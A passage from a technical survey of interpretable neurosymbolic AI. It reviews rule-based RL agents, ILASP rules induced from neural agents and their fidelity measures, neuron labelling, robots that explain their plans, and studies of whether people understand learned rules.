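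*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) presents SCoBots that learn to find objects from unlabelled images and whose final stage is a set of rules. Learning to find objects makes the agents less dependent on ready-made object lists, but they still use a neural network to do it.

Training perception together with the rules can change what the rules mean. In one of Evans and Grefenstette's experiments, ∂ILP had to learn the relation "one less than" from images of handwritten digits, and it could also adjust which number it assigned to each image. It learned to treat an image of n as the number 9 − n and then used the ready-made predicate for "one more than". For example, it treated an image of 3 as 6, and the next number, 7, corresponded to an image of 2. The answers were correct, but the rule described the opposite of what the agent was doing, and only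 someone who examined the network's assignments could have known this.

People usually supply the predicates. For NUDGE, the researchers chose predicates such as "close by" and "has the key", and they acknowledge that it can fully imitate a neural agent only if this vocabulary is rich enough. They suggest predicate invention as future work, but they also criticise earlier systems for inventing predicates without a clear meaning. The pred in the grid rules is a fair example of such a predicate. An agent limited to a designer's concepts is easier to read, but one that forms its own can express things the designer did not think of.

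BlendRL has a language model write the predicates, which saves an expert's time and produces familiar names. As with VisualPredicator, though, a reader has to check a Python program to know what a name means, such as how near a monkey must be to count as close.

Names can mislead even when people choose them. NUDGE's designers labelled its actions to make the rules clearer, using right_to_key, for example, for moving right to get the key. One published rule for the fish game is labelled up_to_eat, but it applies only when the other fish is bigger than the agent, and the agent has to avoid bigger fish.

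## Rules induced from a trained neural agent

NUDGE and BlendRL use weighted rules to choose some or all of their actions. Most reinforcement learning agents have only a neural network, so anyone who wants to read their policies has to work out rules from their behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) does this with ILASP, which learns ASP rules, and proposes four measures of what the rules show about an agent.

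### From a driving record to rules

In the first of the three tasks, a neural network drives a simulated car through an intersection. At each step, it can slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. It loses 5 points for a collision and gains points for driving fast and for reaching its destination. For each of up to 15 vehicles, it receives six numbers that give the vehicle's position, velocity and heading.

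ILASP needs facts instead of numbers, so Veronese and colleagues designed a feature map that translates each state into facts. Its predicates express whether another vehicle is nearer or farther than a given distance, whether it is crossing the intersection, and whether it is in the agent's lane or directly in front. The map uses only the vehicles' positions, so speed cannot appear in the rules, although the network receives it as input.

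Each state, together with the action the network took in it, becomes one example. Suppose that vehicle 3 is crossing nearby and the network slows down. The example then looks roughly like this:

```
facts:            obs_is_crossing(3), obs_is_close(3,15)
must follow:      slower
must not follow:  idle, faster
```

ILASP looks for rules that, given the facts, entail the first action but not the other two. According to *Inductive general game playing* (2019), ILASP guarantees that no shorter hypothesis would solve the task. Newer versions search somewhat like Popper. They build up constraints that every solution must satisfy, as *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) describes.

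In the rules learned from the fully trained driver, the agent sets its speed mainly by its distance from the vehicles crossing the intersection, and it accelerates only if no other vehicle is in the way.

The second task takes place in a warehouse, where two agents fetch shelves and earn a reward for each one they deliver. Three of the ten rules for one agent are:

```
forward ← ego(n), good_shelf(north,D), D ≤ 1
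right   ← ego(g), goal(east,D), D ≥ 1
forward ← ego(g), agent(east,D), D ≥ 0
```

The first rule makes the agent move forward if it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north. The second makes it turn right if it is carrying a wanted shelf and a delivery point lies to the east. Both seem sensible. The third makes it move forward if it is carrying a wanted shelf and the other agent is anywhere in view to the east. There is no obvious reason for this, and the rule may only reflect a coincidence in the record.

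People can also misread a short rule. One rule for picking up a shelf requires a wanted shelf to be at distance zero to the south and distance zero to the east. Veronese and colleagues say this means the agent is one cell below the shelf, but a reader would naturally think the shelf is in the agent's own cell.

### Measuring the match between rules and agent

Fidelity is how closely a set of rules reproduces the behaviour of the system that it is meant to describe. Veronese and colleagues measure one side of it with the activation rate, which they calculate for each action:

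```
activation rate = times the agent took the action and the rules derive it
                  / times the agent took the action
```

If the network accelerated 100 times and the rules derive "faster" in 80 of those states, the rate is 0.8. The formula looks only at states in which the network accelerated, so it ignores every state in which the rules derive "faster" and the network did something else. Suppose the full record has 1,000 steps:

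| | Rules derive "faster" | Rules do not |
|---|---|---|
| Network accelerated | 80 | 20 |
| Network did something else | 300 | 600 |

The activation rate is still 0.8, but only 80 of the 380 derivations, or 21%, match what the network did. Three rules without conditions, one for each action, would score a perfect 1 for every action, yet a reader would learn nothing from them. The rules and the network agree about accelerating in 68% of all states, but rules that never derived "faster" would agree in 90%. Because both the activation rate and the agreement figure can mislead, a reader needs all four numbers.

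The learning task discourages false derivations. Each example lists the actions that must not follow, so a rule that derives "faster" while the network was braking violates that example. But rules that satisfied every example would have an activation rate of 1 on the same record, and the reported rates are much lower. *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) explains that ILASP can leave examples uncovered if the user gives each one a finite penalty. Veronese and colleagues do not mention penalties or report how often their rules derived an action that the agent did not take.

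The paper also defines an activation rate for a whole set of rules as the sum of the rates for each action. Three actions at 0.8 each would give 2.4, or 240%, but the graphs show overall rates well below 100%, so these are presumably averages.

### Which predicates matter, and how far two policies differ

The second measure, feature coverage, is the share of all rule conditions that use a given predicate. Excluding numerical comparisons, the ten warehouse rules contain 24 conditions. Of these, 10 concern what the agent is carrying (42%), 8 concern wanted shelves (33%), and delivery points and the other agent account for 3 each (12.5%). Each condition counts equally, regardless of how often its rule applies.

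The other two measures compare two sets of rules, which may come from different agents or from one agent at different stages of training. Syntactic distance compares the text of the rules for an action:

```
syntactic distance = 1 − (rule bodies in both sets / rule bodies in either set)
```

If each set has two rules for loading a shelf and the sets share one, there are three different rule bodies, and the distance is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The bodies must match exactly, so "at most 1 cell away" and "at most 2 cells away" count as completely different.

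Semantic distance measures how much the conclusions of two sets of rules differ when both are given the same facts. If one set derives "faster" and the other derives both "faster" and "idle", they share one of two conclusions, so the distance is 0.5. Veronese and colleagues average this distance over many states. Using the same formula to compare the rules with the agent's own actions would reveal false derivations, but they only compare sets of rules with each other.

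### Results in the three tasks

At the intersection, the activation rate was high for slowing down and accelerating but lower for keeping the same speed. Veronese and colleagues note that keeping a low speed is quite different from keeping a high one, so no simple rule covers both. Their feature map also has no predicate for speed, which adds to the difficulty. Feature coverage was highest for distance and for vehicles crossing, while the predicates for the agent's lane and the vehicle in front were almost unnecessary.

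In the warehouse, the overall activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The explanations became more accurate, as Veronese and colleagues conclude, but they were still poor, since choosing one of the four actions at random at each step would give an average rate of 25%.

The rates for single actions were more informative. The rate for loading a shelf rose considerably, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed, a difference that total reward could not have shown. Veronese and colleagues suggest that this is because loading has one clear effect, whereas an agent can replace a right turn with three left turns. The vocabulary may also be responsible, because no predicate gives the direction the agent faces. If "north" is a compass direction, moving forward brings the agent closer to a shelf in the north only when it already faces north.

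The semantic distance between the two warehouse agents fell during training for every action except turning right, while the syntactic distance hardly fell. The agents apparently came to behave more alike even though their rules still looked different. Their shared reward could not show this either, because it counts deliveries.

In the third task, two agents defend a target from an adversary that does not know which of two landmarks is the target. The defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders divided the work, each covering one landmark. But part of the difference could come from ILASP, which may find different rules for similar behaviour. Comparing two sets of rules learned from separate records of the same agent would show how large this effect is, but the paper does not include this comparison.

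The adversary's activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero. Veronese and colleagues explain that the landmarks were often almost level with each other, so the adversary rarely moved vertically. But the activation rate divides by the number of times the agent took the action, so rarity alone cannot make it zero. More likely, ILASP had too few examples of vertical movement to learn a rule that covered them.

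In the warehouse and the adversarial game, the distances kept changing after the total reward levelled off, which suggests the agents were still changing their policies without gaining more reward.

To test which predicates the rules depended on, the researchers randomly changed the constants in them, for example by replacing "carrying a wanted shelf" with "carrying an unwanted shelf". In the warehouse, the activation rate fell most when they changed what the agent was carrying or the positions of wanted shelves. It fell least when they changed the other agent's position, so they suggest a designer could drop that predicate. In the adversarial game, changing any of the predicates made little difference. They take this to mean all the predicates are equally important, but the result would be the same if the activation rate depended little on any of them.

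The rules describe one moment at a time. Veronese and colleagues propose extending them to sequences of events, and leave tests with users and with more complex systems, such as robots, to future work.

### A description and the mechanism behind it

Even rules that matched every recorded action would describe only what the agent did. The network computes each action from up to 90 numbers without using the rules, and very different computations can produce the same actions in the recorded states.

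One Pong agent lined up its paddle with its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. ILASP could have learned the rule "move up if the ball is above your paddle" from its games, since that rule would probably have matched most of its moves. But the rule would have been wrong about how the agent chose those moves, and it would have stopped matching them once the opponent was invisible.

Recording more ordinary games would not have exposed the error. If rules match an agent in all of 3,000 states drawn independently from its usual experience, we can be 95% confident that they fail in fewer than about 0.1% of such states. That calculation does not cover states outside the agent's usual experience, such as those in a game with an invisible opponent. Many sets of rules can agree on every recorded state and disagree elsewhere, as the red rule and the ball rule did for the robot with the falling objects.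 ILASP chooses the shortest set, but nothing in the network's training favours behaviour that can be described briefly in the researchers' predicates.

Veronese and colleagues tested rules learned in a warehouse with 32 shelves by calculating their activation rates on records from warehouses with 80 shelves, or with one wanted shelf at a time instead of two. The rates fell, especially in the larger warehouses, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high, and they see the loading rules as candidates for reuse in harder tasks. In the adversarial game, moving the landmarks closer together or farther apart changed the rates less. The paper does not specify whether the new warehouse records came from the original agents or from others trained in the new warehouses. If they came from other agents, the test shows that the rules suit the task, but not that they predict what the original agents would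 do there.

### Labels for hidden neurons

Finding out how a network works requires looking inside it. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, do this for an image classifier that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They studied a layer of 64 neurons near the output and, for each neuron, looked for a concept that describes what makes it respond. The classifier is not an agent, but the method should also work on other networks if someone can label their inputs.

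The researchers used concept induction, a relative of ILP. It takes positive examples, negative examples and an ontology (a set of classes with relations such as "every skyscraper is a building"), and returns a class expression, a logical description that should fit the positives and none of the negatives. For each neuron, the positives were pictures that produced at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negatives were pictures that produced at most 20%. The ontology contained about two million classes from Wikipedia. People had already listed the objects in each picture, and a program matched these objects to classes by name.

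For neuron 1, the best expression was "crosswalk". For neuron 51, it was "road and car", which requires both. The search program scored expressions by coverage:

```
coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that do not fit) / all examples
```

To confirm the labels, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each one and fed the results to the network. They accepted a label if at least 80% of the pictures activated its neuron. Of 186 pictures of crosswalks, 165 (89%) activated neuron 1, compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels. Most of the crosswalk pictures that didn't activate the neuron were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in the training data.

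Fourteen neurons never responded to any picture. Labels for the other 50 all had a coverage of at least 0.96, but only 20 passed the test with new pictures. Neuron 60, for example, had the label "paper towels and jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures activated it. The way coverage is calculated may partly explain why labels with high scores failed, because with 10 positives and 990 negatives, an expression that fits no picture scores 0.99.

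The researchers then tested the 20 accepted labels on pictures they had held back. For 19 of them, pictures of the labelled concept produced significantly higher activation than other pictures. The exception was "building", whose neuron was activated by 81% of building pictures and 73% of the others.

Dalal and colleagues compared their method, concept induction, with two others that use neural networks to suggest labels. CLIP-Dissect, which matches pictures with common English words, produced accepted labels for 8 neurons, and the language model GPT-4 produced them for 27. The researchers favour concept induction because it gave more distinct labels and because a person can follow its reasoning. GPT-4's labels were often broad, such as "kitchen" or "street scene", which are close to the classifier's own categories, but it labelled more neurons than concept induction did.

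Unlike Veronese and colleagues, Dalal's group also measured how often neurons responded to pictures that didn't match their labels. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation", responded to 96% of pictures of central reservations, but also to 85% of other pictures. Counting only activations above 60% of the neuron's maximum reduced the 85% to 3%. The paper does not report how many central reservations this stricter threshold misses. Combining neurons also reduced false responses. The four neurons that respond to skyscrapers all responded together to 81% of skyscraper pictures and only 13% of others.

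The paper misinterprets these error figures, however. About 12.4% of pictures without a buffet activate neuron 62, labelled "buffet", above 20% of its maximum. Dalal and colleagues conclude that when the neuron responds this strongly, it is wrong at most about 12.4% of the time, but the share of wrong responses also depends on how common buffets are. If 100 of 10,000 pictures showed a buffet, at most 84 of them would activate the neuron that strongly, since only 84% of buffet pictures activate it at all. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 pictures would also do so, and at least 93% of the strong responses would therefore be wrong.

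Even a reliable label does not show how the classifier uses a neuron. Neuron 1 responds to crosswalks, but the classifier may not rely on it to recognise a street. The researchers could test this by changing the neuron's activation and checking whether the classifier's answer changes, but they did not report such a test. They also studied only one layer of one network, and their method needs pictures with lists of the objects in them, which are expensive to prepare.

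### Asking a network questions in logic

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes that people query a trained network in first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "for some", and correct it in the same language. Its demonstration also uses an image classifier. To give the network a concept of stripes, a user collects pictures with and without them. A simple classifier called a linear probe learns to tell the two groups apart from the activations in one layer. The probe then serves as the predicate stripe(x), which takes a value between 0 and 1.

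The user can now ask how far the network's behaviour agrees with a rule such as:

```
for every x: if equid(x) and stripe(x), then zebra(x)
```

Here equid(x) means that x belongs to the horse family. Over 3,000 pictures, the rule had a truth value of 0.98, so the network classified almost any striped, horse-like animal as a zebra. This included a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes. To change this, the user added another rule, under which a striped member of the horse family that is not black and white is not a zebra. The new rule's truth value rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five rounds of further training with the rule as a constraint. The network's value for "zebra" on the quagga picture was then 0.08, although its value for "striped member of the horse family" was still 0.97.

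Veronese and colleagues' rules leave the agent unchanged, whereas this method lets a person act on what a query reveals. The evidence is thin, though, because the demonstration follows a single picture, with no report of whether the retrained network became worse at recognising anything else. The probes are also open to the same doubt as neuron labels, since a probe can find stripes in the activations even if the network does not use them. And as the paper acknowledges, "for every x" covers only the pictures available, though in logic it can cover infinitely many cases. A truth value of 0.94 therefore does not guarantee that the network will follow the rule on new kinds of pictures.

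## A robot that gives reasons for its decisions

The rules that ILASP induces describe a neural agent's choices, but the agent does not use them. A robot that plans with explicit rules can use those same rules to answer questions about its choices. Mohan Sridharan and his colleagues have built several systems that do this. *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, 2021) describes one that lets a Baxter robot arrange objects on a table, learn rules missing from its belief base, and explain its plans on request.

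### The robot's beliefs

The robot's belief base is an ASP program with three kinds of rule:

- Causal laws state what actions do, such as "putting X on Y causes X to be on Y".
- State constraints link facts that hold at the same time, such as "if X is below Y, then Y is above X".
- Executability conditions state when an action is impossible, such as "the robot cannot pick up X if X is below Y".

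Given a goal, a solver finds an answer set that contains a plan and the facts the robot expects at each step.

The designers supplied the predicates, including those for size, shape and surface. The robot learned to recognise ten spatial relations, such as "above" and "touching", from labelled images. If its vision software gives an observation a high probability, for example at least 0.9, the robot adds the observation to its beliefs and treats it as certain.

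The robot also distinguishes between believing that something is false and not knowing whether it is true. Suppose its unreliable grip sensor gives no reading while it is carrying a book. A rule against putting down a book that the robot believes it is not holding would not apply, because the robot does not know whether it is holding the book. The designers' stricter rule forbids putting down a book unless the robot knows that it is holding the book.

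### From a question to an answer

Suppose that a blue block is on an orange one and the goal is to move the orange block to the table. The robot picks up the blue block at step 0, puts it on the table at step 1 and picks up the orange block at step 2. A person asks, "Why did you pick up the blue block at time step 0?" The robot answers as follows:

1. It turns the speech into text, reduces the words to a fixed vocabulary, and recognises a question about why it took the action pickup(blue) at step 0.
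2. It looks at its later actions and finds rules that could have prevented them. For pickup(orange), one is "the robot cannot pick up X if X is below Y".
3. It substitutes the blocks for the variables, which gives the condition below(orange,blue).
4. It checks its beliefs. The condition held at step 0 but not at step 1, so picking up the blue block removed an obstacle.
5. It puts the obstacle and the later action into a template, and replies that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one.

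The planner had to obey the rule in this answer, so the rule affected the plan. But the robot does not compare its plan with others, so its answer does not explain why it put the blue block on the table instead of on another block.

### A learned rule in the answer

In one experiment, Mota and colleagues removed five rules from the belief base, including the one about picking up an object below another. Without that rule, the robot may try to take the orange block first. It then expects to be holding the block but observes that it is not. The robot looks for a missing executability condition when it does not observe a fact it expected, and for a missing causal law when it observes a fact it did not expect.

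To find the missing rule, the robot simulates the action in many starting arrangements. For each one, it records the relations among the objects and whether the action had the expected result, then fits a decision tree to these records. A branch of the tree becomes a candidate rule if it covers at least 5% of all the examples and at least 95% of the examples it covers have the same outcome. The robot keeps the candidate if it also holds for new examples and reappears over several rounds of learning.

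A slipping gripper can produce the same mismatch as a missing rule. Mota and colleagues assume that hardware failures are rare, but they report an error rate of about 15% for manipulation. Repeated rounds of learning should filter out some of the resulting mistakes.

Over 20 runs, 69.2% of the learned rules exactly matched a missing one. The figure rises to 96% if rules with irrelevant extra conditions count as correct. Under one such rule, the robot no longer holds an object after putting it down, as long as it is not holding some other object.

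In a simulated demonstration, a robot used a rule it had learned to explain one of its beliefs. The robot had put a white cube on a green cylinder, and a person asked why it did not pick up the cylinder later. It replied that the cube was on the cylinder. When asked why it believed that, it said that it had put the cube there at step 4. The robot could trace its belief to its own action only because it had learned the causal law about putting one object on another.

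### Scores for the answers

Mota and colleagues tested the robot on 800 questions about real scenes and 800 about simulated ones. They compared the facts in each answer with those in a reference answer produced partly by hand. Precision is the share of facts in the robot's answers that were also in the reference answers, and recall is the share of reference facts that the robot included. The table shows the results for real scenes, in percent.

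| Question | Precision without learned rules | Precision with them | Recall without learned rules | Recall with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the plan? | 78.5 | 100 | 67.5 | 100 |
| Why did you do this? | 76.3 | 95.3 | 66.8 | 95.3 |
| Why did you not do that? | 96.6 | 96.6 | 64.0 | 100 |
| Why did you believe this? | 96.7 | 99.0 | 95.6 | 100 |

With the learned rules, every score in the simulated scenes was also at least 93%. The scores without them are harder to interpret. A robot can read its plan directly from the answer set, so it should be able to describe even a bad plan perfectly. The low scores for describing plans presumably mean that the robot's plan differed from the one in the reference answer. If so, the table measures the quality of the robot's knowledge as well as the accuracy of its explanations.

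### Explaining decisions about a partner

Later versions deal with other agents. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025) summarise a system that also reasons with a quickly learned model of a human partner. In *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2026) tested its successor in a simulated home, where it helps a person with household tasks without communicating about who will do what. It predicts the person's actions with small decision trees and uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to predict the next task.

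In one exchange, when asked why it didn't look for a water glass, the agent replies that it predicted the human would find the glass. The agent can also answer "what if" questions. It starts from the latest observed state, predicts everyone's actions up to the step in question, substitutes the hypothetical action and works out the result.

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do this? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
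| Why did you not do that? | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Why did you believe this? | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| What if someone did this instead? | 1.00 | 0.78 |

These scores come from 32 questions and ten household situations, a much smaller test than the one for the Baxter robot. The reference answers came from the agent's own saved answer sets, so an answer could score perfectly even if it was based on a false belief. The "human" was another program, and the test did not measure whether explanations help people.

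The agent also cannot give a rule-based reason for everything it does. It justifies the last action in a plan by citing the goal, but the goal may include a task that the language model suggested. A second program checks these suggestions against past routines, but no rule in the belief base explains why the model made them.

### What an explicit belief base allows

The simplest use of an explicit belief base is to trace a conclusion to its premises. In an example from *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020), a robot believes that an object is unstable. It finds a rule with that conclusion, that objects with a small base are unstable. It then finds a rule for "small base", which applies because the object is big and rests on a small object. The robot continues until it reaches facts that don't come from a rule, such as observations.

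Tracing can fully explain a decision only if rules produced every step. When the Baxter robot's rules cannot determine whether a stack is stable, a neural network classifies it, and the trace stops there. Mota and colleagues suggest that the learned rules help explain the network because both are learned from the same images. But the two could rely on different features, so the rules' fidelity to the network needs to be tested.

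A trace can also be incomplete. If several chains of rules support a belief, the robot picks one at random. When asked why it did not put an orange cube on a blue one, it replied only that the blue cube was small. It left out the default rule that large objects on small ones are unstable, and the fact that it had no evidence of an exception.

A person can also ask what would follow if a fact had been different. For example, if the blue block had started on the table, nothing would have prevented the robot from picking up the orange one first. The designers answer such questions by changing the fact and running the solver again. They have to decide what else changes with it, since a block that is not on the orange one must be somewhere else, and they assume that the rules still hold. Answers about a partner also depend on predictions. The household agent's model of the human was right 85%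 of the time, so if its errors are independent, three predictions in a row are all correct about 61% of the time.

The solver also finds contradictions, because a program whose beliefs conflict has no answer set. In one test, a person told the Baxter robot to put a tennis ball on the small blue cube, which conflicted with the robot's default about stability. The belief base contains special rules that allow an exception to a default when there is no other way to make the beliefs consistent. The robot used one of these rules and placed the ball. When the person asked why it believed the ball was on the cube, the robot said it had observed the ball there and did not mention the exception.

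The solver can find a contradiction this way only if a rule makes the two beliefs incompatible. It also cannot identify which belief is wrong, so a robot may have to guess. In an example from *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI*, by Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri, a robot expects a cookbook to be in the kitchen but finds it in the living room. Its explanation includes someone moving the book, which nobody observed. This is reasonable, but the listener needs to know that it is a guess.

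Designers can also remove learned rules and see what changes. With the learned rules, 90% of the Baxter robot's plans for real scenes were optimal and none were incorrect. Without them, 40% were optimal and 49% were incorrect. The effect on speed varies between systems. *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning Guiding Deep Learning for Explainable Visual Question Answering* (2019) describes a robot that took six times as long to plan without its learned rules, while the Baxter robot's planning time differed by about 4%. Both tests removed the learned rules together, so they do not show the effect of any single rule. Removing one rule at a time can also mislead, because a rule may seem useless when another rule does the same job.

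The Baxter robot makes this kind of comparison itself. Suppose it has learned one rule that an object is unstable on an irregular surface, and another that applies only when the irregular surface belongs to a large object. It tests each rule on ten labelled scenes and keeps the more accurate one. It also gives each learned rule a strength that fades unless it uses the rule or learns it again, and it deletes rules that become too weak. This keeps the belief base small, but the robot could forget a correct rule about a rare danger.

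### Proving that something never happens

Designers may also want to prove that a robot will never take a certain action. Proving that a system meets a precise specification is called formal verification. Engineers have used it on flight control software, pacemakers and computer chips, according to *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

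Two of the five rules that the Baxter robot had to relearn are enough to illustrate such a proof:

```
pickup(X) is impossible    ← in_hand(Y)
at the next step: in_hand(X) ← pickup(X)
```

Suppose the robot starts with an empty hand, takes one action at a time, and can get an object into its hand only by picking it up. While its hand is empty, one action can add at most one object. While it holds an object, the first rule prevents it from picking up another. So no plan of any length leaves the robot holding two objects, which testing alone could not establish because it could never cover every plan.

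Attempting the proof can also expose a badly learned rule. If the robot had learned only that it cannot pick up X while holding a large Y, the proof would fail, because under that rule the robot could still pick up a second object while holding a small one.

However, the proof covers only the robot's belief in_hand, which may not match what its hand is holding. If the grip sensor misses an object, the first rule does not apply and the robot may reach for another. A stricter rule could allow a pickup only when the robot believes its hand is empty, but the sensor could still wrongly report an empty hand. Sensing errors also affect explanations. The Baxter robot's vision misjudged about 15% of spatial relations, so the robot could correctly trace a decision to a false belief about where a block was.

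Muehlhauser quotes two further warnings about formal methods. John Fox wrote in 1993 that a guarantee is only as good as the designer's ability to anticipate conditions and hazards. Jonathan Bowen and Michael Hinchey noted in 1995 that even in CICS, a project often cited as a major success, engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system.

### Muehlhauser's three doubts

In a post, Muehlhauser summarises a common view that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones. Each statement in a logical system has a precise meaning, so people can examine it and sometimes prove what follows from it, which is much harder with a neural network's weights. Muehlhauser then questions whether this view holds for very large systems, whether "logical" is the right way to separate transparent systems from opaque ones, and how much transparency depends on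 the interface.

Muehlhauser points out that designers can express the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. One reader replied that a system is transparent if people can write valid proofs about its behaviour. This test is useful, but it doesn't cover whether the symbols mean anything to a reader. The household agent's decision trees are easy to read even though they are statistical, while a logical rule full of invented predicates such as p1 may be hard to read.

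The same reader argued that even the best tool for training a neural network would produce a black box unless it also supplied a formal model of the network, and that such a model would leave no reason to run the network. But an approximate model can reveal something about a network without being good enough to replace it, as ILASP's rules for the warehouse agents did.

The interface matters for logical systems too. The Baxter robot's belief base contained the default about stability, but its short answer about the blue cube omitted it. Reading the formulas directly can also mislead. Dodampegama and Sridharan print the rule behind the answer about the water glass with an extra "not", which reverses its meaning, and Jakubczak and colleagues print two observations about the cookbook the wrong way round. These are presumably misprints, but they show how easily people overlook a single symbol.

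Other readers debated whether transparency helps with safety at all. One argued that reviewers who see how a program works will skip tests they would otherwise have run. Another gave the example of quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on almost any random list but very slow on a few unusual ones. Testing it on a thousand random lists would probably miss these, but analyzing the method would reveal them. The first reader answered that serious testing would not rely on random lists alone.

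### From 35 rules to 100,000

The doubt about size is the hardest to settle. Muehlhauser accepts that a system of 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network of 200 variables, but asks whether it would still be clearer with 100,000 of each. He adds that people can at least ask a Bayesian network what it believes about X, which may not be possible with a logical system. One reader objected that this works only if the network has a variable for X and people know which one it is. Another pointed out that a Bayesian network can also answer questions that match no single variable, such as how likely A is given B.

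Sridharan's robots show that people can ask a logical system questions, but the robots' rule sets are small. The full program for the household agent has 9 causal laws and 26 executability conditions. The simulated home has about 10²⁵ possible states with one human and one agent, yet the agent plans in about half a second, partly because it ignores rooms and objects irrelevant to the task. This is good evidence that a few rules can cover a huge number of situations, but it doesn't show that people could understand a much larger program.

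The size of a belief base probably matters more for some uses than for others. To trace one conclusion, a person needs only the chain of rules that led to it, and that chain may be no longer in a large belief base than in a small one. Checking how rules interact gets much harder with size, because 35 rules form 595 pairs, while 100,000 form about five billion. Defaults add to the difficulty, because an exception anywhere in the belief base can cancel a conclusion that otherwise looks sound.

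Learned rules can also be wrong. At the 96% accuracy of the more lenient count for the Baxter robot, 4,000 of 100,000 learned rules would be wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* that learned rules are very sensitive to noise, so the share of wrong rules could be higher outside a laboratory. A person could trace the effects of any faulty rule, but would first have to find it among the others.

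## Whether people understand learned rules

Designers often justify logical rules by their readability, but readability doesn't guarantee that people can use the rules. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie set out three standards for machine learning. A weak learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people, so that those who study its output perform the task better than they otherwise would. Popper and Metagol are strong learners because they produce explicit rules, but only tests on people can show whether they are ultra-strong.

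### Measuring comprehension

Researchers compare two groups of people. Both briefly study a set of examples, and one group also receives an explanation based on the rules a program learned from those examples. Both groups then answer new questions without looking back at the material.

```
effect of the explanation = average score with it − average score without it
```

If the groups average 75% and 60%, the effect is 15 points. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative, provided that the effect is too large to be due to chance.

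This measure is based on what people can do, which is better evidence of understanding than their own opinion. But it can underrate a clear explanation, because an explanation has no effect when the task is easy to learn from examples.

### Meaningful and meaningless names

In 2017 Ute Schmid, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues studied how invented predicates affect comprehension. They showed people logic programs that defined family relations, such as grandparent and ancestor. Some programs used invented predicates, and the predicates had either meaningful or meaningless names. The researchers measured how accurately people applied each definition, how long they took to inspect it, and whether they could give it a suitable name. Comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained meaningless symbols.

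To understand the definition of grandparent that uses the invented predicate inv, for example, a reader has to work out that inv means "parent". This is easy because everyone knows about families, but it is much harder if the predicate describes something the reader has never thought about.

A meaningful name can cause the opposite problem by making a program seem to understand more than it does. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of this in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A researcher who calls the main part of a program UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott advised researchers to rename it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understands.

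His test also works for learned concepts. A reader can cover up the name and ask whether the definition alone justifies it. The exploring robot's rule for a "stool" would fail because it also fits chairs. But Schmid's results suggest that readers would make more mistakes if an agent's designers left every predicate with a meaningless name like G0034.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) added a second experiment to test whether Metagol met Michie's highest standard, ultra-strong learning. It used a fictitious chemistry so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. People could not learn the relational concept from the examples, but they could correctly apply the definition that Metagol had learned. This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. It suggests that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to use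 once stated, and that an agent that found such relations could teach its designers something.

### When an explanation does harm

The later study by Ai and colleagues used a game in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which the researchers disguised because many people already play it perfectly.

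Participants answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards. Each question showed a position that the player could win in one, two or three moves. During training, everyone chose between two moves in each of nine positions and then learned which was right. One group also saw an explanation in words and pictures, based on rules from a learning program called MIPlain.

In noughts and crosses, MIPlain's rules depend on the idea of a pair, which is two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty. With shorter names and some steps combined, two of the rules are:

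```
win2(A,B) ← move(A,B), pairs(B,x,2), pairs(B,o,0)

win3(A,B) ← move(A,B), pairs(B,x,1),
            move(B,C), pairs(C,x,0), win2(C,D)
```

A, B, C and D are positions of the board. Under the short rule, X makes a move that gives X two pairs and leaves O with none. O can block only one of the pairs, so X wins with the other. Under the long rule, X first makes a single pair, which O has to block, and then applies the short rule.

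Suppose that X has the top left corner, O has the top middle square, and it is X's turn. Under the long rule, X can take the middle left square, which makes a pair down the left side. O blocks it at the bottom left, and the board is now:

```
X  O  .
X  .  .
O  .  .
```

The short rule now applies. If X takes the centre, X has a pair across the middle row and another on the diagonal, while O has none. To apply the short rule, a player has to imagine one future position, whereas applying the long rule from the start means imagining three and remembering what to check in each.

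### Rule length and mental workload

Ai and colleagues explain harm by two limits, which together form what they call a cognitive window. The first concerns the size of the program. If a program has n rules, p predicates and m rule templates with at most j conditions each, the number of possible programs of that kind is

```
mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)
```

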